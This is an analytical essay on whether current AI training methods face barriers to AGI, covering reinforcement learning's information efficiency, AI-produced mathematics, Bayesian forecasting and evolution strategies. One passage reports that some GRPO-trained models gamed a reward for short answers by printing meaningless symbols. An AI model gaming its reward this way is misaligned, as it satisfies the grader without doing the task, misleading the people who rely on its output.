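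This can take a very large number of attempts. If a decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, about 100 attempts, half with it and half without, are enough to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the same confidence requires about 40,000 attempts. Most decisions in a long task probably have an effect closer to the smaller one.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford AIGI, 2025) expresses the problem in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A language model chooses each token from around 100,000 possibilities, so finding out which one came next provides at most about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of this, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1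 bit, however long the attempt was.

| Stage of training | Tokens per piece of feedback | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on long mathematical reasoning | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that take a person an hour or two | about 1 million | less than 0.000001 |

The bottom figure is about three million times smaller than the top one. Ord had to guess the length of the longest attempts, because companies do not publish it, but a tenfold error would change little. Also, a grade carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 1 in 100 it carries 0.08 bits on average.

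Ord notes that these are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that a model may not reach them. Partial marks could raise the ceiling, though he doubts that a model would get more than a few useful bits from them. Some information is also more useful than the rest, since a grade always bears on the task and the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever does. He expects the disadvantage of reinforcement learning to be a loss of breadth, because pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers choose to train.

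*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a longer reply, takes up his point about relevance. It accepts the count of bits but notes that if bits per token decided everything, training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token would work better than reinforcement learning. In practice it works worse. Reinforcement learning can also take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or thousand updates, and ten updates sometimes bring strong gains. The proposed explanation is that nearly all the bits in token prediction are irrelevant to success and obscure the few that matter. The post calls itself speculative and gives no measurements, but its explanation fits the success of reasoning models better than the raw count does.

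The same explanation implies that a few well-aimed bits can adjust a model already close to the desired behaviour, but cannot teach it a language from nothing. If a model never succeeds at a task, every attempt gets the same grade, and the grades provide no information for updating the model. Developers deal with this through "mid-training", in which the model first learns to predict many examples of the kind of work they want. So reinforcement learning on long tasks still depends on having good examples of them.

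Ord makes a separate argument about cost in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning per answer. Companies could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate is based on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

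Ord published the bits calculation in October 2025. By the following spring, the longest time horizon had grown several-fold, so the shortage of information has not stopped progress on long tasks with checkable results. His prediction about breadth has held up better. OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs but poor at writing inference code, and METR found that models have weak judgement. Both findings are consistent with a method that mainly improves the skills developers train for, although models may do worse at inference code and judgement simply because they are harder.

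The weakness comes from the training signal. A failed attempt contains much more information than its grade, such as error messages, experimental results and a client's reply. People use these to work out what went wrong, which is how someone can learn a lot from a single year-long project. Developers can recover some of this information by splitting a task into stages with their own tests, or by having a second model mark each step. Gradient descent would work just as well with this richer signal, but it is hard to produce a trustworthy one for work that nobody can check along the way.

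### New concepts and open problems

A fundamental doubt about language models is whether they can have ideas of their own. Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the person who has it came up with it instead of copying it, even if others had it first. For example, a child works out largely alone what chairs have in common, and later connects that idea with the word "chair". He thinks children do most of their learning this way and language models don't. If he is right, a model's command of existing ideas is poor evidence that it could ever add new ones.

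Demski shared some of this doubt. The models he used explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any error he could find, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. He also cited an experiment that points the other way. Researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write the function's code, although the code appeared nowhere in the examples. This is a small case of inferring a general rule from scattered evidence, which is more than rearranging text.

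Open mathematical problems are a harder test, because no training text contains the answer and other people can check it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. The problems were called "open" only because Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, did not know the answers.

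The results of 2026 are much stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May the company shared an unreleased model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes one mathematician praising the ingenuity of the proof's ideas. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself, was also impressed.

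A company can announce its successes and keep quiet about its failures, so such results do not show how often a model succeeds. FrontierMath Erdős was built to measure that. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each hard and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

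Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and that four other leading models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different setups brought Astra's total to 5 and cost more than $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but it solved a third in only two of four attempts and the last two in one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts at the unsolved conjectures produced no solutions. Luck therefore mattered for some conjectures, but most seem to have been out of the model's reach at these budgets. Requiring Lean also makes the test harsher than ordinary mathematics. The unit-distance disproof takes 18 pages in English, but the Lean version has 1.2 million lines because it has to derive a deep result that the English version cites.

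By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, which an unreleased model had largely written. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. These figures don't give a success rate, because a group may cover several problems and nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

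The checking of these results has only begun. Within a day, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 others to fix proofs, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Those without one are probable at best. Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, so experts still have to confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

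The most famous claim has stronger support. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Whether they can had been an open question for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that mathematicians have confidence in it because of a Lean check, though it still faces further scrutiny.

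These results may not refute Benson-Tilsen, because Lean can certify that a proof is correct but not that its ideas are new. Scientific American reports that the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof, called forcing, came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress with a colleague and adopted their method, which the company denies. Experts also told the magazine that two of the most exciting of Astra's ten results use ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

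So recombination probably explains a good part of the record. But human mathematicians also combine other people's methods most of the time, and a system that does this well enough to settle questions that had defeated experts can do a great deal of skilled work. In mathematics, the claim that models only interpolate between things they have read is no longer tenable. Still, in nearly all these cases, people had already posed the question and defined its terms. Nobody has yet pointed to a definition or theory from a model that other mathematicians then adopted, though the results are too recent to expect that.

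Some mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the problems in the 722 manuscripts, because the questions are so specific or run against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, that would be evidence of the independence that Benson-Tilsen finds lacking, though a system that picks its own problems can also pick easy ones. The manuscripts' poor writing makes any new concepts harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

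In history or management, computers can't check whether a new concept is good. If models turn out to be bad at forming concepts in these fields, the cause may again be a shortage of feedback. No evidence so far suggests that gradient descent itself is the cause.

### How far could AGI do without them?

AGI has to do nearly all the cognitive work of skilled people, but it doesn't have to learn that work the way they do. Human-level sample efficiency is therefore the easiest of these abilities to do without, because a company can spread even a very high training cost over billions of uses.

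A system that can't form deep new concepts could still count as AGI under the "nearly all" wording, because most accountants, engineers and lawyers spend their whole careers using concepts that other people formed. The lack of this ability might matter more for the search for better learning methods than for ordinary work.

Better credit assignment is harder to do without. A system can learn long tasks by practising their shorter parts and studying human examples, and the rise in time horizons suggests that this works well. It would be least effective for tasks that can fail even when every part looks fine, such as a company merger or a five-year research programme.

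Continual learning is the hardest missing technique to replace, because almost every skilled job requires it. An employee is usually more useful after a year than in the first week, and much of the difference is knowledge that only people at the firm have. General retraining cannot supply that knowledge, so a frozen model would have to get it from notes and long contexts. An employer could test this by giving one agent a year of the firm's records and another agent none, then comparing both with experienced staff. If the records closed most of the gap between the agents and the staff, continual learning would not be a barrier to AGI. If they did not, poor sample efficiency would matter after all, because a single workplace cannot provide a million examples of each task.

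## How should forecasters weigh the absence of observed barriers?

None of the weaknesses of current models has stopped their progress so far. Many forecasters conclude that there is probably no barrier between today's systems and AGI, because earlier obstacles have been overcome and nobody can identify a new one that is sure to stop progress.

An article in AI Frontiers reports that on part of SPACE, Apple's test of visual reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. The writers suggest that ordinary development may keep closing the gap, which is reasonable, since scores rose 27 points in fifteen months and only 18 remain. But they also describe IntPhys 2, a test from Meta that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible. The best models at the time did only slightly better than chance on it. Progress on visual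 reasoning is much weaker evidence that ordinary development will close this second gap, which has barely moved.

### Bridges, livestock and markets

In his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen disputes an argument he often hears, that AGI could come at any time because researchers have removed the blockers that current systems used to face. He thinks this would make sense from someone whose design for AGI had lacked one part that somebody else had just built. But he suspects that most people who make the argument have no design and don't think they need one. He replies that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing blocks it from doing so. Somebody has to arrange the steel so that it carries the load, and hardly any of the possible arrangements do.

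He grants that some things work by default. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short AGI timelines, pointed out to him that things that grow tend to succeed unless something stops them. Livestock breeders, for example, get results while understanding almost nothing about what goes on inside the animals. An engineer who has designed many similar devices can also assume the next one will work unless it has a visible fault, such as needing a metal with impossible properties. And when many competitors in a market want to provide something feasible, one of them usually finds a way.

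Benson-Tilsen thinks breeders and engineers succeed because they start with things that already work. Evolution had refined the animals before anyone bred them, and engineers reuse proven designs. Nobody has built anything like AGI, so AI developers have no such starting point. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if they were varying and selecting digital copies of human brains. He also objects to the market argument, because competition is a reason to expect that somebody will eventually work out what is missing, but is no evidence that anybody already has or that no discovery is needed.

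The comparison with livestock has become harder to dismiss since 2023. Reinforcement learning now starts from a pretrained network with a huge range of abilities and strengthens whatever succeeds, much as breeding does. Its prospects depend on whether pretrained networks contain the abilities it needs to build on, which Demski identified as a likely crux of the debate. Benson-Tilsen thinks they do not, because people write down very little of how they think. Mathematicians, for example, publish proofs but leave out the false starts and habits of mind that led to them. Demski expects models to learn much of what is missing through practice, since a model that keeps getting better at proofs will at some point have to invent abstractions while it reasons. The mathematical results of 2026 show that practice achieves more than Benson-Tilsen's view suggested, at least for proofs.

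Demski also objects that the bridge argument proves too much, because a random heap of steel is almost never a bridge but often becomes one when engineers are working on it. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but replies that anyone who predicts completion within a few years should know roughly what remains to be done. He thinks a forecast made without that knowledge should spread over many decades. His own 2023 forecast gave a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075. It used a demanding definition, on which AGI reshapes the world through its own discoveries. The bridge argument is therefore a good reason not to be confident that AGI is near, but it doesn't make a barrier likely.

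### "We just need X"

A related argument is that only one thing is missing. Benson-Tilsen has heard this about memory, self-play, continual learning, sparsity and learning over long periods, among others. One version is that today's algorithms can learn anything given enough data, and self-play produces unlimited data, so AGI will come soon after researchers add self-play.

He mainly repeats the bridge reply, but adds that X in the argument means a powerful and general ability, while X in a research paper is usually one limited instance of it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The "self-play" of evolution, or of children, has a far richer structure, so AlphaZero's success doesn't mean that researchers have most of what self-play could provide. The same confusion can arise with continual learning. Continual backpropagation keeps small image networks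 learning through thousands of tasks. Someone could fairly call that a solution to loss of plasticity, but it does not let a language model learn an accountant's job by doing it for a year.

A crude version of X is sometimes enough, though. Training on checkable problems is a narrow way to teach reasoning, but the reasoning carried over to much messier work. A forecaster who hears that researchers have "solved" X has to compare what the new method does with what the argument for AGI requires.

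### When the absence of a barrier is evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the absence of an observed barrier is evidence against one only to the extent that a real barrier would have been observed by now. It is strong evidence if a real barrier would almost certainly have appeared already, and no evidence if the barrier would still be hidden.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that a barrier lies on the way to AGI. Getting there takes 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute in total (12 successive tenfold increases), and developers have crossed 8 without meeting a barrier. Of 1,000 possible worlds that fit the forecaster's starting beliefs, 400 have a barrier and 600 don't.

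If the barrier was equally likely to be anywhere along the way, two thirds of the 400 worlds have it in the first eight orders of magnitude. The record rules out those 267 worlds. Of the 733 worlds that remain, 133 have a barrier, or 18%.

Now suppose any barrier had a 90% chance of lying in the last four orders of magnitude. The record then rules out only 40 worlds, leaving a barrier in 360 of the remaining 960, or 38%. Eight orders of magnitude of success lower the probability by only 2 or 3 percentage points here, compared with 22 in the previous case.

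| Assumption | Chance of having seen no barrier, if there is one | Probability of a barrier now |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere in the 12 orders | 33% | 18% |
| 90% chance that it is in the last four | 90% | 38% |
| Equally likely anywhere, but AGI takes 16 orders | 50% | 25% |
| Equally likely anywhere in the 12, but tests miss half of the barriers already reached | 67% | 31% |

The last two rows show how other assumptions affect the result. Nobody knows how far away AGI is, and the further away it is, the more likely a barrier becomes. Tests can also miss a barrier that models have already reached if it limits only an ability the tests don't measure.

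An optimist and a sceptic can agree on every benchmark result and still disagree about the future without either making a mistake. More results of the same kind won't settle their disagreement, because it is about where a barrier would be.

### Reasons to expect a barrier late

Tests that share a blind spot move a case towards the 38% figure. Suppose each of ten tests has a 30% chance of revealing a barrier if one exists. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so finding nothing lowers a 40% prior probability of a barrier to 2%. If they all miss the same things, ten tests provide no more evidence than one, and finding nothing lowers the probability to 32%.

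Benson-Tilsen argues that AI benchmarks share a blind spot because nearly all of them use tasks that are short, easy to score and similar to many existing examples. He thinks AI research has the same bias and contrasts it with evolution. Natural selection acts on the whole organism, so a genetic change that improves the mind only after 20 years of life can spread just as one with immediate effects can. Developers mostly try out ideas in small, cheap training runs, so they find the improvements that show up in those runs. Demski agrees that this should produce an uneven set of abilities. Developers may also neglect abilities their tests don't measure, so a barrier to those abilities could go unnoticed for years.

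A barrier would also appear late if it affected an ability that only AGI needs. A model that writes code for an hour doesn't have to notice three months into a project that the plan was wrong. If current methods can't teach models to do this, nobody will find out until models regularly attempt such projects. Benson-Tilsen compares extrapolating from easier tasks to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but only because people invented engines.

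Another reason for caution is that growth may depend on a limited resource. Demski compared the rise in AI capabilities to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water comes from another dam upstream, the stock of human-written data, whose gates are now fully open. If he is right, the fast rise of recent years is weak evidence about what will happen once that data is used up. Demski doubts that the data is close to running out, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has since added a source of capability gains that doesn't depend on human text in the same way.

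Finally, a test cannot reveal a stall once models have reached its ceiling. METR's older tasks, for example, could hardly distinguish a model stuck at a time horizon of 20 hours from one that had reached 200. Forecasters shouldn't count progress as free of barriers if nobody can measure it well. If good measurements covered only six of the eight orders of magnitude in the example, the 18% would become 25%.

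Some evidence points the other way. Many sceptics thought language models were weak in unfamiliar environments, but the models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing within six months. OpenAI's agents also improved on real research tasks that nobody had designed as a test. For abilities with quick, checkable results, forecasters would probably have seen some sign of a barrier by now, so the 18% case fits better. The 38% case is a better fit for judgement and learning on the job, because researchers have only begun to measure them.

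### Whack-a-mole

If OpenAI's perplexity graph is right, the company gained little from pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and progress continued because developers had found a new training stage. The claim that no barrier has appeared may therefore be false in the narrow sense of sufficiency. It is more accurate to say that developers have got past the obstacles they met, which raises the question of how many more there are.

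Mateusz, who attended a live session of the 2025 debate, took an argument from disputes about AI safety and applied it to capabilities. In those disputes, a pessimist names a danger, an optimist proposes a fix, and the pessimist names another danger. Eventually, the pessimist says, the optimist should expect dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming of language models and Demski can suggest a way around it, but after enough rounds Demski should expect further shortcomings that nobody has described. Only a systematic understanding of intelligence would deal with them all in advance. Demski calls this the whack-a-mole argument.

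He replies that in safety, the first problem people miss may kill them, whereas a failed attempt in capability research costs some money and the researchers can try again as often as they like. They don't need a general theory, because they can deal with each shortcoming when it appears. He adds that AI systems might take over much of the work, which would mainly affect how long a delay lasts.

Unlimited retries make eventual success likely, but a forecaster also has to estimate when it will come. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe, so a forecaster who dismisses the sub-problems might as well dismiss the whole problem. When Demski worked through the next few years, he noted that major changes in training had come about once every two years. At that pace, people would make only one or two more before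 AI systems had to speed up the research or the money for scaling ran out. He lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

Researchers also have to notice a failure before they can try again. If a test takes a day, they can run hundreds one after another in a year. But if a failure shows only after a system has spent a year on the job, they get one result a year from each line of work, however much computing power they have. Demski's reply is therefore weakest for shortcomings that benchmarks are slow to reveal, which are also the ones most likely to have stayed hidden.

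Forecasters can roughly estimate the number of unknown shortcomings with the method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent catches. Suppose one critic lists 8 shortcomings, another lists 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's items, so her 6 are probably about half of the total, which suggests there are 12. Together the critics named 10, so about 2 are missing. Real critics read one another, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and this method gives too low a number.

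The list of known shortcomings has hardly grown in three years. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay already mentions poor sample efficiency, continual learning, long time horizons, weak formation of new concepts and tasks that are hard to score. Those are still the main complaints at the end of 2026. This is some evidence against there being many unknown shortcomings, though new ones may appear only after developers have fixed the old ones.

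Benson-Tilsen thinks models could remain uncreative even as developers keep adding to the list of tasks they can do, so his worry may not be about many separate obstacles. Demski compares this argument to the "god of the gaps", the habit of explaining by divine action whatever science hasn't explained yet. The objection applies to a critic who defines creativity as whatever models can't yet do, because that critic will always find a gap, but it would fail against one who fixed the definition beforehand.

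### The record of resolved forecasts

Sceptics' past predictions are another source of evidence. The best record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate track records) forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, giving low probabilities to the outcomes that occurred.

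| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes favour the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters', by a ratio that is probably much closer to 2.5 to 1 than to 65 to 1. The higher ratio comes from multiplying the four probabilities in each column, which gives about 0.2% and 0.003%. This treats the outcomes as independent, but all four depended on the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Treating them as a single surprise and comparing the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, gives the lower ratio.

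In late 2025, the institute's expert panel made another forecast that soon looked too low. Its median forecast for the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment under the post, this was 5 problems out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could be between about 15% and 60%, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks.

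The panel's next forecast already looked low by May, though it had not yet failed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the expected rise had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left.

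Forecasters underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't justify a general rule that technology beats expectations. In the 2022 tournament, the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. That is evidence for extrapolating trends, but many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which such a program predicts well.

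Forecasters who expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but too low on cybersecurity (82% actual, 62% forecast) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (80.9% actual, 88% forecast).

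Yet people in that survey who expected such machines after 2030 scored only slightly better than people who expected them by then, and the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark results but disagree about how much those results have to do with AGI. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore provides little evidence about whether timelines are short or long.

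### How much should a failed prediction count?

A sceptic's failed prediction should count against a barrier in proportion to how much more likely the models were to succeed without the barrier than with it. With the same 40% prior, suppose a sceptic said that models would not do some task by 2026, but they did. If they had a 20% chance of success with the barrier and a 60% chance without it, the probability of the barrier falls to 18%. If the prediction had little to do with the barrier, so that the models had a 50% chance of success even with it, the probability falls only to 36%.

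Many failed predictions came from expecting slower progress, without any particular barrier in mind. That may be true of a superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal. A reply under *The case for AGI by 2030* calls the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of AGI "pretty weak evidence", partly because their forecasts of computing power were very wrong. Those errors are a fair reason to trust the estimates less. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so short-term failures may be weak evidence about who is right in the long run.

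Benson-Tilsen describes another reason for caution, which he calls the missing update. When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people raise their estimate of the model's intelligence, but they should also lower their estimate of how much intelligence the task requires. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that fluent conversation requires general intelligence. If it does, a language model has a 10% chance of managing it, and if it doesn't, a 60% chance. Once a model converses fluently, the probability that conversation requires general intelligence falls from 50% to 14%. Demski accepts part of this, but adds that the first aeroplanes were poor ones, and that the abilities people expected to come with fluent conversation may arrive later.

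A sceptic can also avoid being proved wrong by never making a testable prediction. Benson-Tilsen dislikes requests for one, because models may turn out to do the chosen task without creativity, and critics then accuse him of moving the goalposts. His complaint is reasonable, but results can't support a claim that they could never count against. He did predict that, within a few years, language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times might be a better figure.

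His prediction about concepts has held up so far, even though models have proved far harder theorems than most people expected. This is only weak evidence for the prediction, because a new concept can take years to be accepted.

A forecaster should also count every prediction made in advance, by optimists as well as sceptics. Among hundreds of sceptics, some will make embarrassingly wrong predictions even if a barrier exists, and people remember those. Among the optimists, another participant under *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology executives keep moving their dates so the breakthrough always stays equally far away. Sarma and colleagues note that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities are reliable.

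### Observations that would change the estimate

The most useful observations are ones that a barrier would make much more or much less likely. Several would raise the probability of one:

- Models keep improving on checkable tasks while their judgement stays flat for two or three generations, although developers are trying hard to improve it.
- Each tenfold increase in effective compute brings smaller gains than the last on many different tests, none of them near its ceiling.
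- An agent with a year of a firm's records does hardly better at its work there than an agent without them, and newer models don't change this.
- Models become good at a new kind of work only after developers have bought large numbers of human examples of it.

Others would lower it:

- Models complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest both as triggers for revising the assumptions behind long timelines.
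- Mathematicians or scientists take up concepts that a model introduced, and build on them.
- A model matches earlier ones with hundreds of times less data. Benson-Tilsen would rightly exclude a small model trained on the internal activity of a large one, because the large one has already used the data.
- A system solves more than 95% of olympiad problems without any human mathematics in its training. A commenter proposed this test, and Benson-Tilsen said that it would be "really crazy to see".
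- Scores rise at the usual pace on abilities that sceptics chose before the models' training began.

A high score on another test with short tasks and automatic marking should change a forecaster's estimate very little, because people who expect a barrier and people who don't both predict it.

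## What could replace gradient descent, and at what cost?

If a barrier turns out to lie in gradient descent itself, developers will need another way to train AI systems. Researchers have already trained small language models largely without backpropagation, and as a last resort someone could try to repeat evolution on computers. The alternatives differ enormously in cost, and some share gradient descent's weaknesses.

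### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy trains a network by trying out random changes to its parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version. The program makes several copies of the network and adds a small random number to each parameter of each copy. It scores each copy on the task, then rescales the scores so that above-average copies have positive scores and the rest have negative ones. It multiplies each copy's random changes by its rescaled score, averages the results across copies, and adds a small fraction of that average to the original network's parameters. It then repeats the process with new copies of the updated network.

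The scores contain information about the slope, even though nobody computes it here. In the earlier example, the error is (w − 3)² and w starts at 0. A copy with w = 0.1 has an error of 8.41, and a copy with w = −0.1 has an error of 9.61. Dividing the difference, −1.2, by the distance of 0.2 between the copies gives −6, the same slope that calculus gives.

When a model has many parameters, comparing two copies gives the slope only along the random direction in which they differ. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that averaging such estimates over many directions approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective. Evolution strategies therefore follow roughly the same slope as gradient descent but estimate it by testing randomly altered copies, so they replace backpropagation more than they replace gradient descent.

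### Why the naive cost grows with the network

A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, is typically about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of parameters. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a network with about 350 million parameters, where the formula gives 0.00004.

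Averaging over n random directions improves the estimate slowly. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) shows that the squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is about d/n. With a billion parameters, it takes a billion directions, and so two billion runs of the network, to make the error as small as the gradient itself. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient with the compute of a few runs.

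Each run also takes more compute in a bigger network. If the number of directions and the compute per run both grow in proportion to d, the compute for an equally accurate step grows with d². Doubling the size of the network then quadruples the compute for that step, whereas with backpropagation the compute only doubles. A developer can take many rough steps instead of a few accurate ones, but then the number of steps tends to grow.

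*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that greatly reduces the computation needed for each trial. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million parameters, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs a random number for each. EGGROLL can instead draw two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiply every number in one by every number in the other to get all the changes. The altered copies of the model then share most of their calculation, so a chip can evaluate many at once. This makes training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster than with an ordinary evolution strategy.

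This shortcut loses hardly any accuracy. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) treats the objective as locally linear and finds that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at that width. The estimate is still about as noisy as an ordinary evolution strategy's with the same number of copies, so EGGROLL reduces the compute needed for each trial but not the number of trials.

### Fine-tuning large models

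Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies do well at fine-tuning with only 30 copies per step, although the drawbacks above suggest they should do badly on models with billions of parameters. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, allowing each the same number of trial answers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by four of the seven models.

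| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The researchers also rewarded a model for short answers. In some GRPO runs, the model learned to print a few meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not do this, even without the penalty.

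Sarkar and colleagues got similar results on harder problems than Countdown, which is one narrow puzzle. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model on 32 chips for 12 hours. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. On problems from HMMT, another competition, it rose only from 11% to 13%. GRPO needed too much memory to train this model in the same setting.

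So few copies may be enough partly because a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few combinations of parameters then matter, so the effective number of dimensions is far below the number of parameters. Backpropagation also has less of an advantage here than in pretraining, because when the only feedback is a grade for the whole answer, reinforcement learning too has to find a good direction from noisy trials. Both explanations depend on starting with a capable model, and gradient descent trained all of these models.

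### Pretraining from scratch

No published experiment has used an evolution strategy to pretrain a language model that competes with leading ones. Ma and colleagues tried the version that needs the least compute, with one random direction per step, on a 355-million-parameter network built like GPT-2. Its error stalled near 8.5, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 4,900. A standard form of gradient descent got the error below 3.0, a perplexity of about 20, in the same number of steps. This is a failure of the one-direction version only, since nobody has tried anything close to 355 million directions per step.

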